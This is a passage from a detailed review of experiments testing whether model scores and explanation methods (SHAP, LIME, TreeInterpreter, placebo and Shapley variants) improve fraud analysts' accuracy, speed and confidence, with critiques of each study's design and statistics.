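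The agreement figures deserve the least weight, though they look dramatic. Kappa compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each verdict; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each analyst approved 77% of payments at random, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases, both approving 59% and both declining 5%. With the score on screen, pairs of analysts agreed 63.3% of the time, so kappa was just below zero. They agreed 76.7% of the time with data only and 84.6% with LIME.

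But an eighth of 200 payments is only 25, and an eighth of 300 is about 38. With so few shared cases, and so few declines among them, a few different verdicts would change kappa a lot. Jesus and colleagues also suspect that the small set explains much of the fall.

### Different lists, similar accuracy

The three methods often listed different fields for the same payment. On average, SHAP and LIME shared about two and a half of their six fields, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than one and a half. This overlap is well above chance, since two random lists of six drawn from 111 fields would share about a third of a field, but it is still low for lists meant to explain the same score.

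LIME's explanations were the most repetitive. Together they used only 34 of the 111 fields, whereas SHAP's used 89 and TreeInterpreter's used 107. LIME's most common reason appeared for nine payments in ten, so it could do little to help an analyst tell one payment from another, and it took up one of only six places. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that LIME again used the fewest fields, 31 of 112, in a later set of payments from the same retailer.

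The overlap figures may understate the conflict, because they don't account for colour. Two lists could both include the age of the account, one in red and the other in green. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 19 of 25 data scientists said they would count such a difference in direction as a disagreement. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it. The analysts in the experiment saw only one list per payment, so they could not have noticed such a conflict.

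Yet accuracy hardly varied with the explanation method. The lists from LIME and TreeInterpreter had the least in common, but analysts' accuracy with them differed by only 2 points. Perhaps the analysts paid little attention to which fields were listed, or the sample was too small to show a difference.

The analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably and LIME least. On the statement about deciding faster, LIME's ratings differed significantly from those of both other methods, and the analysts were in fact slowest with LIME. Jesus and colleagues suggest that LIME's repetitiveness put the analysts off. Ratings of usefulness differed significantly across the three methods as a group, but not between any single pair, and ratings of how well the explanations covered the relevant information did not differ significantly. Many answers were neutral and hardly any were extreme.

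The ratings are less informative about accuracy. TreeInterpreter, the favourite, had the lowest accuracy of the three, while LIME had the lowest false positive rate and the highest agreement. None of those gaps was significant, so they don't show that the analysts preferred the worse tool. But a company choosing by the ratings would have been choosing mainly for speed. Experts can also approve of explanations too easily. The three analysts in 2021 were less enthusiastic than the fraud experts in an earlier case study, *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), who readily trusted the explanations they saw, did not question them even when provoked, and mistook them for accounts of what had caused the fraud.

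### Was the score an anchor?

Anchoring is one possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. The score may have influenced how the analysts interpreted everything else on the screen, which would have led to more mistakes because scores in the review band are a poor guide.

Jesus and colleagues suggest only that accuracy may have fallen because the payments lay close to the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. That explains why the score didn't help much, but not why it lowered accuracy, because the data-only payments came from the same band. If the drop was real, it must have had another cause, possibly anchoring.

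The other results give little support to the idea that the analysts relied on the score. If all three had relied on it, their verdicts should have become more alike, since they saw the same number for the same payment. Agreement fell instead, although only a few cases were shared. The score also didn't push the analysts towards one verdict, as they declined 25% of payments without it and 22% with it. It is also hard to say how a score from the middle of the range would affect a verdict. An analyst might take 560 as a hint of fraud, as a sign that the model's result was inconclusive, or as a reminder that most payments with such scores are fine.

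A simpler possibility is that the analysts looked less carefully once they had the model's score, which would be closer to automation bias. They spent a quarter less time on each payment. But they spent about as little time when they also had SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations, and got more payments right, so speed alone doesn't explain the result either, unless the explanations compensated by directing analysts to the right fields.

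The experiment could have tested the anchoring idea more directly. The model had scored the data-only payments too, but the analysts did not see those scores. The researchers could have checked whether analysts' decisions followed the score more closely when it was visible, especially for frauds with low scores and legitimate payments with high ones, where overreliance would have shown up. The published results do not include this comparison, so they do not show how often the analysts followed a wrong score.

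The closest thing to such a check is an incomplete one using data from the later repeat. Martin and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about simulated reviewers, tested how well the model's score predicted the analysts' verdicts when the analysts could see the score and an explanation. In pairs of payments where analysts judged only one fraudulent, that one had the higher score about 70% to 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The analysts may have followed the score, or they may equally have reacted to the same suspicious address that had raised it. Only a comparison with hidden scores could separate these two possibilities, and the paper does not include one.

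The repeat experiment gives another reason for doubt, because the same analysts, working with a realistic share of fraud, were more accurate with the score than without it. Anchoring may still explain the 2021 result, but a chance fluctuation combined with the uneven samples explains it at least as well.

### Practice, fatigue and only three people

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences between stages. The analysts already knew the software, but some of the 15 seconds they saved in the second stage may have come from settling into the experiment. Similarly, they may have regained some accuracy in the third stage because they had got used to the score, and they might have done so without any explanations.

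Practice should have raised accuracy, so it cannot explain the fall in the second stage. Fatigue or boredom could have caused the fall, but then accuracy should have kept falling through the 900 payments of the third stage, and it rose instead. The order of the stages is therefore a bigger problem for the apparent benefit of explanations than for the apparent harm of the score.

The fixed order did have the advantage of putting the data-only stage before analysts had seen any explanations. An analyst who has seen hundreds of them knows which fields the model relies on and may look for those fields even when the screen shows only the data. Varying the order between analysts would have spread both problems across the conditions, but three stages can be ordered in six ways, and three analysts could have covered only half of them.

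The small number of analysts also makes the accuracy tests less reliable. The tests treat the decisions in each condition as independent, but three people made them all, each making about 67 of the 200 decisions in each of the first two stages. If one analyst's accuracy had fallen from 62% to 50% in the second stage for personal reasons, such as a heavy week at work, the average would have fallen by 4 points. That is more than half of the drop that remains after allowing for the uneven mix of fraud.

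Recruiting more analysts would not have been simple. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, who worked with the same three, no others were available for this retailer's payments. A result about these three people is useful to the retailer because they will use the screen, but it is a much weaker guide for any other company.

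## The repeat with real fraud rates, money costs and placebo explanations (2022 to 2024)

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment with the same retailer, model and three analysts, but with payments the analysts had not seen before. Four of the nine authors worked at Feedzai and four at Carnegie Mellon University. The team thought the 2021 experiment was too unlike the analysts' real job, and made several changes at once: a realistic share of fraud, an option to escalate, a measure of how much money errors cost, more payments, and two kinds of sham explanation as placebos. This time the model's score made the analysts more accurate. The explanations still did not, and two of the three explanation methods slowed them down. The paper first appeared in 2022, and the figures below come from the 2024 conference version.

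### Closer to the analysts' real work

The researchers had 231,362 payments from late September to late November 2019. The retailer's software automatically approved the 82.1% that scored below 500 and declined the 3.2% that scored above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some others selected by the retailer's rules. The researchers kept the real share of fraud among payments scoring between 500 and 617, about 15%.

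They compared seven versions of the screen, or arms, with 500 payments each. The first showed only the payment data, and the second added the score. Three more added an explanation from SHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME, in the same six-field panel as before, and the last two added a placebo explanation. They assigned payments to arms at random, but all three analysts went through the arms in the same order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last.

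Analysts could now escalate a payment, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that a senior analyst would have reached the right verdict on each escalated payment and added ten minutes to the decision time, but no senior analyst reviewed these payments. After every payment, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and whether they had had enough information. All seven arms gave these ratings, including the two without explanations, which the 2021 questionnaire had left out.

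One placebo listed fields that software picked at random. The other listed irrelevant fields, such as the seconds in the time of the order or the last two digits of the IP address. If analysts had done better with SHAP than with the score alone, the reason could have been that SHAP picked the right fields, or that a panel of any kind made people slow down and look again. If random fields helped as much as SHAP's, the choice of fields would not matter. But a random list might include a useful field by chance, such as the age of the account, and so help a little through its content. Irrelevant fields can't help in that way, so any benefit from them would have to come from having a panel on the screen.

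### Counting errors in money

Approving a fraudulent order for a $2,000 laptop costs a retailer far more than declining a legitimate order for a $15 phone case, but accuracy counts them as equal mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of attainable revenue lost through wrong decisions.

If an analyst approves an honest customer's $100 order, the retailer earns $100 now and, by the study's estimate, another $300 from later purchases. An approved legitimate payment of value *v* is therefore worth (1 + λ)*v*, with λ = 3.

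If the analyst declines it, the retailer doesn't lose the whole $400, because the customer may pay another way and may come back. In the study, the chance of losing this sale is β = 0.5 and the chance of losing the customer is δ = 0.1. The expected loss is (β + δλ)*v*, which is 0.8 times the payment, or $80.

A missed fraud costs much more. The shop loses the goods and pays the chargeback and the surcharge. In the longer term, thieves may notice that the shop is lax, and card processors may penalise it for a high fraud rate. The study sets the total cost at three times the payment, so a missed $100 fraud costs $300. (The paper gives this weight as −3, because it is negative revenue, and then adds it to the regret. That would make missed fraud lower the regret, so the weight has to be positive in the formula.) A fraud that the analyst stops neither costs nor earns anything.

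Writing *V* for the total value of each group of payments, PDR is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{good, declined}}+3\,V_{\text{fraud, approved}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{all good}}}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and misses 7 of the frauds and declines 10 of the good payments. The missed frauds cost $2,100 and the declined sales cost $800, for a total of $2,900. The 85 good payments could have brought in $34,000, so PDR is 2,900/34,000, or 8.5%.

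Other mixes of errors cost almost exactly the same:

| Frauds missed (of 15) | Good payments declined (of 85) | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 18 | 77% | $2,940 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 10 | 83% | $2,900 | 8.5% |
| 8 | 6 | 86% | $2,880 | 8.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

Between the first row and the third, accuracy rises by nine points and the retailer gains $60. The last row is a hypothetical analyst who approves everything. This analyst would have been more accurate than the real analysts in any of the seven arms, but would have cost the retailer far more than the other three in the table.

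The costs also imply when an analyst should decline a payment. If the chance of fraud is *p*, approving a $100 payment loses 300*p* dollars on average and declining it loses 80(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 80/380, so an analyst who wants to minimise PDR should decline once the chance of fraud passes 21%, rather than the 50% threshold that maximises accuracy.

The researchers chose these costs after the experiment, based on the data and conversations with the analysts. Choosing them that late would be a concern if the results depended on the exact values, but the researchers tried other values and report that the findings held. One weakness of PDR is that it assumes every escalated payment ends correctly. An analyst who escalated everything would therefore have a PDR of zero, and only the time taken would reflect the extra work.

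### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| What the analyst saw | PDR | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Mean time | Mean time without the escalation charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
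| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random fields | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant fields | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

The last column is not in the paper. It takes the published average and subtracts ten minutes for each escalated payment.

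The score cut the average time per payment by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001) and cut escalations by more than half (p = 0.003). These results largely overlap, because the average includes an assumed ten minutes for each escalation. With data only, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which added 35 seconds to the average. With the score, escalations added 13 seconds. So roughly four-fifths of the saving is the time of senior colleagues whom the analysts no longer consulted, and its size depends on the ten-minute assumption. The analysts themselves were only about six seconds faster.

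Accuracy rose by almost six points when the analysts had the score (p = 0.03). They caught about the same share of the frauds as before, but wrongly declined 12.0% of the good payments instead of 18.7%. PDR barely changed, because declining a good payment loses less money than missing a fraud.

Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to PDR, accuracy, recall, the false positive rate or escalations, whether the researchers analysed the three methods separately or pooled them. The choice of measure matters, because LIME had the highest accuracy in the experiment but also the worst PDR. If every payment had been the same size, LIME's error rates would have produced a PDR of about 9.7%, so analysts using LIME probably made their mistakes on expensive orders. A few large orders can change PDR a lot, and the difference between LIME and the other methods was not significant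 either.

The experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy from explanations. With 500 payments in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in accuracy is about 5 points either side, assuming independent decisions. SHAP's estimated effect was −0.3 points, so a benefit as large as the 8.7 points estimated in 2021 is unlikely under these conditions. The results for catching fraud are much less precise. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so the interval for a difference in recall is about 16 points either side. Estimated recall was 9 to 11 points lower with each of the three explanation methods than with the score alone. That would be a serious loss if real, but even with the three methods pooled, a simple test gives p of about 0.13.

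The effect on time is clearer. Analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They took 6 seconds longer with LIME, but that difference was not statistically significant. For every 1,000 payments, SHAP would raise total staff time, including senior colleagues' time, from about 14 hours to 19.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They gave the top confidence rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. Explanations raised this by more than 10 further percentage points (p < 0.001). The analysts also rated the information as good (4 or 5 out of 5) for 43% of payments with data only and 54% with the score. Explanations added about 10 points, though this increase is less certain (p < 0.06). Adding the score had also made the analysts more accurate, but adding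 explanations had not. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger group.

The researchers had predicted that more confident analysts would escalate less, but analysts given explanations were more confident and escalated slightly more. The extra confidence does not establish overreliance, because the published results, like those of 2021, do not show how often the analysts followed a misleading score.

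### What the placebos revealed

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. PDR was 9.0% with random fields and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, against 9.7% to 11.6% with the real methods, and accuracy was in the same range. In the fake hotel reviews experiment, random highlighting had produced most of the benefit of real highlighting. In the fraud experiment, the real explanations produced no benefit, so the placebo results support a different conclusion, that the fields SHAP chose were not measurably more useful to these analysts than random ones.

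Recall stands out in the arm with irrelevant fields, where analysts caught only 30% of the frauds, against 49% with the score alone. A simple test of that gap gives p of about 0.01. But comparing seven arms on six measures will turn up a few gaps like this by chance, and the analysts reached this arm at the end of a long experiment. The frauds they missed were probably small, because PDR did not rise much.

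Irrelevant fields also slowed the analysts, by 11 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.08, which counts as a finding here, as in 2021). Analysts looked slower with SHAP than with random fields (p = 0.08), but only because they escalated 16 of the 500 payments with SHAP and 6 with random fields (p = 0.03). Without the escalation charge (last column of the table), they spent as long on payments with random fields as on payments with SHAP, and longer than on payments with the score alone, so they seem to have kept reading the panel whatever was in it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest instead that the order of the arms may explain the difference between SHAP and random fields, because analysts had had time to learn to ignore unhelpful panels before the placebos appeared.

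With placebos, though, the analysts' confidence fell back to about where it had been with the score alone. They also rated the information as much poorer than in any other arm, even the one with data only, although they had the same data plus the score. If confidence had risen with the real explanations only because the analysts had settled in by then, it should have stayed high in the last two arms. So the analysts could tell a sensible list of reasons from a silly one, and the sensible list reassured them but didn't change how well they decided.

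Placebo explanations may satisfy other people more easily than they satisfied the fraud analysts. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people practised puzzles with explanations from a software agent and were then tested. Those who got placebo explanations were about as satisfied as those who got useful ones, but they scored lower. Fraud analysts were probably harder to satisfy because they know what a useful field looks like. Even so, their ratings would have misled anyone who used them to choose a screen, because the analysts rated real explanations much higher than placebos, but their decisions did not differ sharply between the two.

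### What the analysts asked for

After the last arm, the researchers interviewed each analyst about the explanations, how they had balanced speed against correctness, and how much the experiment differed from an ordinary day. The analysts made two main suggestions.

They wanted more context around the listed fields so that they could learn to trust them over time. For example, the panel might show what analysts had decided in past cases with the same highlighted fields. In the phone order example, the entry for the new shipping address could add that analysts had declined 12 of the last 200 orders with one. This would give the analyst information that isn't in the case on the screen, which an ordinary feature attribution doesn't do. But past decisions don't show which orders were actually fraudulent. If analysts have been too hard on customers who move house, a panel like this would encourage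 them to continue.

They also wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the screen. If the shipping address matters most, the software could move the address history to the top, so the analyst wouldn't have to read a list and then search for the details. This would address the extra seconds, the problem that the experiment measured most clearly. Nobody has reported testing either idea with these analysts.

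Chen and Talwalkar, who co-wrote the study, conclude that researchers should stop relying on general-purpose explanation methods and design displays for particular tasks. Their one encouraging result comes from their experiment on matching documents, where a display built for the task highlighted similar passages in the two documents. It led to better decisions than either the score alone or the standard explanations, though it did not explain the model. The participants were substitutes for real reviewers, and it is unclear what the equivalent display would be for a card payment. Chen and Talwalkar also state without qualification that existing methods "are not useful for decision-making", which is more than two experiments can establish.

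### Why did the score help this time?

| | 2021 experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15% |
| Payments per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Possible verdicts | Approve, decline | Approve, decline, escalate |
| Main measures | Accuracy, recall, false positive rate, time | PDR, time |
| Placebos | None | Random and irrelevant fields |
| Questions after each payment | Only with explanations | In every arm |
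| Interviews | None | All three analysts |
| Accuracy, data only → with score | 62.0% → 51.0% | 76.6% → 82.2% |
| Recall, data only → with score | 35.9% → 25.0% | 48.6% → 49.3% |
| False positive rate, data only → with score | 15.7% → 19.6% | 18.7% → 12.0% |
| Accuracy with explanations | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |

Neither experiment found that explanations made analysts significantly more accurate than the score alone. The reversal was in the effect of the score, which appeared to harm accuracy in 2021 and to improve it in the repeat. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their result "a drastically different conclusion from the earlier work", which exaggerates the difference on explanations.

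The new measure can't explain the different result, because both papers report ordinary accuracy. The share of fraud is a more plausible explanation, but the change in the mix of cases isn't enough by itself. With 15% fraud, the error rates that Jesus and colleagues found in 2021 would still have meant lower accuracy with the score than without it, so the analysts must have made different decisions.

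A realistic mix might have led them to do so. Experienced analysts have a sense of whether a payment with a score of 560 usually turns out to be fraud. That would help them in the repeat, but it would make them too lenient in a sample with more than three times the usual amount of fraud. This could explain why they caught fewer frauds with the score in 2021. But if they had been too lenient, they should also have declined fewer good payments, and they declined slightly more.

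The option to escalate doesn't explain the reversal either. Analysts could raise their accuracy by escalating the cases they were most likely to get wrong, but they escalated most when they had only the data. That should have narrowed the score's advantage.

Experience is harder to rule out. Before the repeat, the three analysts had already made hundreds of decisions in the earlier experiment, most of them with a score and an explanation on the screen, so they may have learned to use the score better. But they were already experienced users of the system before 2021, and may not have had much left to learn.

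The remaining explanation is chance. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall gives one measure of how well analysts tell fraud from honest payments. When analysts saw the score, this measure fell from 20 points to 5 in 2021 but rose from 30 to 37 in the repeat. If the score had the same effect both times, results this far apart would occur about 7% of the time, according to a simple test that treats every decision as independent. Since three people made all the decisions, the true figure is probably higher. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation, perhaps combined with the uneven samples in 2021.

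The repeat is the better guide for the retailer because it was larger and closer to real work. It gives weaker support to the paper's broader lesson, that small choices in experimental design can produce misleading conclusions. The lesson may well be true, but the researchers changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them mattered, if any did. A clean test would change only one thing, for example by giving analysts two samples that differed only in the share of fraud.

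### Objections to the repeat

The repeat still had only three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that randomly assigning payments still allows a fair comparison between screens. They also ran a regression on decision time that adjusted for the analyst and the payment's value. The results barely changed: the score shortened decisions by 28 seconds, while SHAP and TreeInterpreter lengthened them by 16 and 14 seconds. They take this as confirmation that their conclusions hold despite having only three analysts. The adjustment accounts for differences in the analysts' average speed, but it doesn't show how a fourth analyst would react to an explanation.

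The fixed order of the arms is a more awkward problem. Analysts approved 72% of payments in the first arm, 81% in the second and about 86% in the two placebo arms at the end. They may have noticed that fraud was uncommon or grown tired of looking for it. When 85% of payments are legitimate, approving more of them usually raises accuracy, so some of the score's apparent benefit could come from this drift towards approval. Drift probably doesn't explain all of it. If the analysts had only become more lenient, letting through frauds and legitimate payments in equal proportion, recall would have dropped from 49% to about 31%, but it held steady. Drift is a better explanation for the lower recall in the arms with real explanations, because recall was just as low or lower with the placebos.

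In the interviews, the analysts said that at work they learn from feedback on their decisions, but the experiment gave them none. This could have put explanations at a disadvantage, because analysts learn that "new shipping address" is often a bad reason only when some of those customers turn out to be honest. Amarasinghe and colleagues agree, and suggest an experiment in which analysts train with each screen and receive a performance review before making the decisions that count. That would be hard to arrange with three analysts who had to take time from their regular work even for the existing study.

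People who know they are in a test may also double-check decisions that they would normally make quickly. This would lengthen the times in every arm, which does little harm to the comparisons between them. More seriously, it would hide automation bias. Analysts who check everything are less likely to be misled by a persuasive list of reasons than they would be on a busy day at work, so the experiment may understate the harm that explanations do in practice.

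Finally, the analysts saw only payments about which the model was unsure. Explaining an inconclusive score may not help much, and explanations might be more useful when the model is confident and a person has to decide whether to overrule it. The design is reasonable for this retailer, whose analysts spend their time on exactly these payments because software settles most of the rest. That reasoning does not apply to a bank such as OCBC, which sends its investigators only the customers with high scores.

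## Eight kinds of Shapley explanation tested on 37 reviewers (2026)

SHAP is a family of calculations that can give different lists of reasons for the same score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who work at Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested eight of them on 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. No variant made people reliably more accurate than having no explanation, but several made them more confident. The researchers conclude that explanations carry a severe risk of automation bias, but their published results don't establish this because they don't show whether people followed wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation.

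### What it means not to know a field

SHAP relies on the expected score for a payment with some of its fields still hidden. A fraud model can't run with gaps in its input, so the software has to fill them with something:

$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X_{F\setminus S}\sim p}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{F\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x_S* are the values already revealed, and *X_{F∖S}* are stand-in values for all the other fields, drawn from a distribution *p*. All eight variants use the same Shapley formula and differ only in *p*.

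That choice can change the list of reasons. Suppose a simple model gives a payment 600 points if the shipping address is new and 200 if it isn't, and doesn't use the internet connection. A quarter of all payments have a new address, so the average score is 300. Among payments from a foreign connection, three-quarters have a new address. A payment with both a new address and a foreign connection scores 600.

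When the only known input is the foreign connection, the software can fill in the missing address in two ways. The marginal method (also called interventional) draws the address from all payments. A quarter of those addresses are new, so the expected score stays at 300. The conditional method draws the address only from payments that also came from a foreign connection, which gives an expected score of 500.

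| Fields known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 300 | 300 |
| New address only | 600 | 600 |
| Foreign connection only | 300 | 500 |
| Both | 600 | 600 |
| **Share of the new address** | **+300** | **+200** |
| **Share of the foreign connection** | **0** | **+100** |

The conditional method credits the connection with 100 points although the model never uses it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether this is a fault. Crediting unused features can help someone looking for hidden proxies. If a lender's model relies on postcodes that correlate with race, the conditional method can give race some credit even though the score doesn't depend on it directly. The marginal method seems better for a loan applicant who wants to know what would directly improve their chances, according to *Explaining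 the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023).

The marginal method also has a weakness: it makes up payments that could not exist. It might combine an account opened yesterday with three years of past orders, and the model's score for such a payment means little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that one group of experts recommends the marginal method for almost every purpose, while another prefers the conditional method for risk management. The two methods agree only when the fields are independent, but signs of fraud tend to occur together.

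Suppose a fraud analyst finds a note on the account showing that the buyer has just moved house. From the marginal list, the analyst can see that the address was the model's only reason for suspicion and that this reason no longer holds. The conditional list also gives the foreign connection as a reason, which the analyst could mistake for independent support for the score.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested these variants:

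| Variant | What replaces a missing field |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The field's average |
| Uniform | Any value within set limits, all equally likely |
| Marginal | Values from a randomly chosen real case, which supplies all the missing fields together |
| Joint-marginal | A randomly chosen real value for each field separately |
| Conditional | Values from real cases that resemble this one in the known fields |
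| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that would get a different result from the model |
| Filtered conditional | Values from real cases whose scores fall within a chosen range |

They left out variants that need assumptions about which fields cause which, or that take too long to compute during a live payment.

### Many reviewers, few of them fraud analysts

The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets. Four were public and covered health risks in pregnancy, German loan applicants, home equity credit and personal income. The fifth was a private set of real card payments, from which the researchers had removed legitimate transactions until there were ten for each fraud. They trained two models on each dataset: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

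For each case, the reviewer saw the model's score from 0 to 1 and how it ranked against other cases. A bar chart showed the four fields with the largest attributions, and short sentences described them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer could also look through the raw data, with the typical range of each number and the past risk for each category. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They could not go back to an earlier case.

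Every variant used the same layout, and reviewers did not know which one they were seeing. Each reviewer saw several conditions in random order, including a control that showed the score without an explanation. The random order avoids the main weakness of the retailer experiments.

The appendices do not report how many of the 3,735 reviews were of real payments, or how many the five professionals did. The participant figures suggest that 20 to 30 people worked on each dataset. If everyone did about the same number of reviews on each dataset they worked on, 630 to 940 reviews were of payments, or 70 to 105 for each of the nine conditions. If the professionals did an average share, they made about 500 reviews across all five datasets, or roughly 56 per condition. In the retailer's repeat experiment, professionals reviewed 500 payments in each arm. Although the 2026 study has many more people,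 it probably contains far fewer decisions by fraud analysts about payments.

The other participants weren't typical laypeople either. Nearly half of the 37 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and 25 had experience with Shapley explanations. But for each dataset, only two to eight of the people who worked on it said they knew the subject. The paper's statistics combine all five tasks, so a fraud analyst counts as a professional even when judging the health risks of a pregnancy. After adjustment for the task, professionals were no more accurate than the other participants (odds ratio 0.94), though their median decision was about 12% faster.

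The researchers also tried to make sure that people were reacting to the definitions and not to computational errors. Computing Shapley values exactly is very slow, and different approximations produce different errors, so the team used the same method for every variant. They trained neural networks to predict each variant's attributions, then compared the predictions with the results of a much longer calculation. They conclude that the networks were accurate enough for any differences to reflect the definitions.

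The network picked the same top field as the longer calculation in 80% to 90% of cases for six variants, but in only 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual one. These two variants raised confidence the most, so some of the explanations their readers found convincing were poor approximations of the intended ones.

### More confident, no more accurate

The paper reports most effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Someone who gets 75% of cases right has odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.19 raises those odds to 3.57 to 1, or about 78% right, and a ratio of 0.76 lowers them to 2.28 to 1, or about 70%.

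The estimates come from mixed-effects models. These estimate effects common to everyone, such as the effect of seeing a conditional explanation, but allow a different starting level for each group in the data, such as one person's reviews. Otherwise, a few unusually careful reviewers could make a variant look better than it is. The researchers also adjusted for the dataset, the uncertainty and error of the model being explained on each case, and how many cases the person had already reviewed.

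| Variant | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.71 to 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.57 | ×1.16 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 0.71 to 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.17 | ×1.03 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.58 to 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.79 | ×1.11 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 0.53 to 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.18 | ×1.01 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 0.81 to 1.74 | 1.20 | 1.52 | ×1.06 |
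| Conditional | 0.99 | 0.68 to 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.23 | ×1.05 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 0.69 to 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.25 | ×1.00 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 0.54 to 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.68 | ×1.04 |

Accuracy, confidence and time are relative to the control. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, because the control had no explanation to rate. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

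Every variant's interval for the accuracy odds ratio includes 1, so no variant clearly helped or hurt. But the intervals are wide enough to include effects that a bank would care about. On cases that people would get right 75% of the time without an explanation, accuracy could have been between 71% and 84% with the joint-marginal variant, and between 61% and 77% with the marginal variant. The average odds ratio across all eight variants is about 0.95, and a rough calculation puts overall accuracy with explanations between 68% and 79% on the same cases. This rules out a large general benefit, but not a modest one or a somewhat larger harm.

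The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers' model allowed for an explanation to help some people and hinder others. If it didn't, even these intervals may be too narrow, although the problem is less serious with 37 participants than it was with three.

The effects on confidence are more convincing. The odds of a higher rating rose by about half with the mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual variants, and all three results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight variants. The share of high ratings would rise by less than the odds. If reviewers had rated 40% of their decisions "strong" without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.55 would raise this to 51%. The result for the filtered conditional variant is significant at the usual 5% level but wouldn't be after the strict correction. The paper's summary says that explanations "consistently increased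 decision confidence", which is fair for the average odds ratio of the eight variants, about 1.29, but hardly for the uniform variant, at 1.02.

Clearer explanations didn't always make reviewers more confident. Reviewers found joint-marginal explanations clearest, but these raised confidence only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. They found filtered conditional explanations confusing, yet seem to have become more confident with them. An appendix attributes the complaint about confusion to professional analysts, but the paper doesn't report separate clarity ratings for the five professionals.

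Reviewers may have felt the extra confidence because more reasons seemed to matter. In the example with the address and the connection, the conditional method turned one reason into two. Reviewers in the experiment always saw four fields, but on some charts one bar made up most of the total length, while on others all four bars were substantial, which may have looked like four pieces of evidence. Consistent with this, the researchers found lower confidence when the attributions were concentrated in a few fields. However, the uniform variant also spread its attributions widely and had no effect on confidence.

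The median decision took 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform variant, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The paper nevertheless says that the choice of variant had no meaningful effect on review time. These two variants were among those that reviewers called confusing. With the marginal variant the difference was 1%, with an interval from 7% faster to 9% slower. That is much smaller than the slowdown that Amarasinghe and colleagues measured with SHAP at the retailer, perhaps because a chart of four fields takes less reading than a list of six, or because most of these reviewers weren't doing a job they already had routines for.

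### The automatic measures picked the confusing variants

Engineers who can't get hold of analysts often choose an explanation method by computing quality measures, without testing it on people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed five such measures for each variant. Deletion removes the top-ranked fields to see how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and insertion puts them back to see how quickly it becomes sure again. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly, and contrastivity is how much it changes when the model's decision flips. Sparsity is how concentrated the attributions are in a few fields, which is supposed to make an explanation easier to read.

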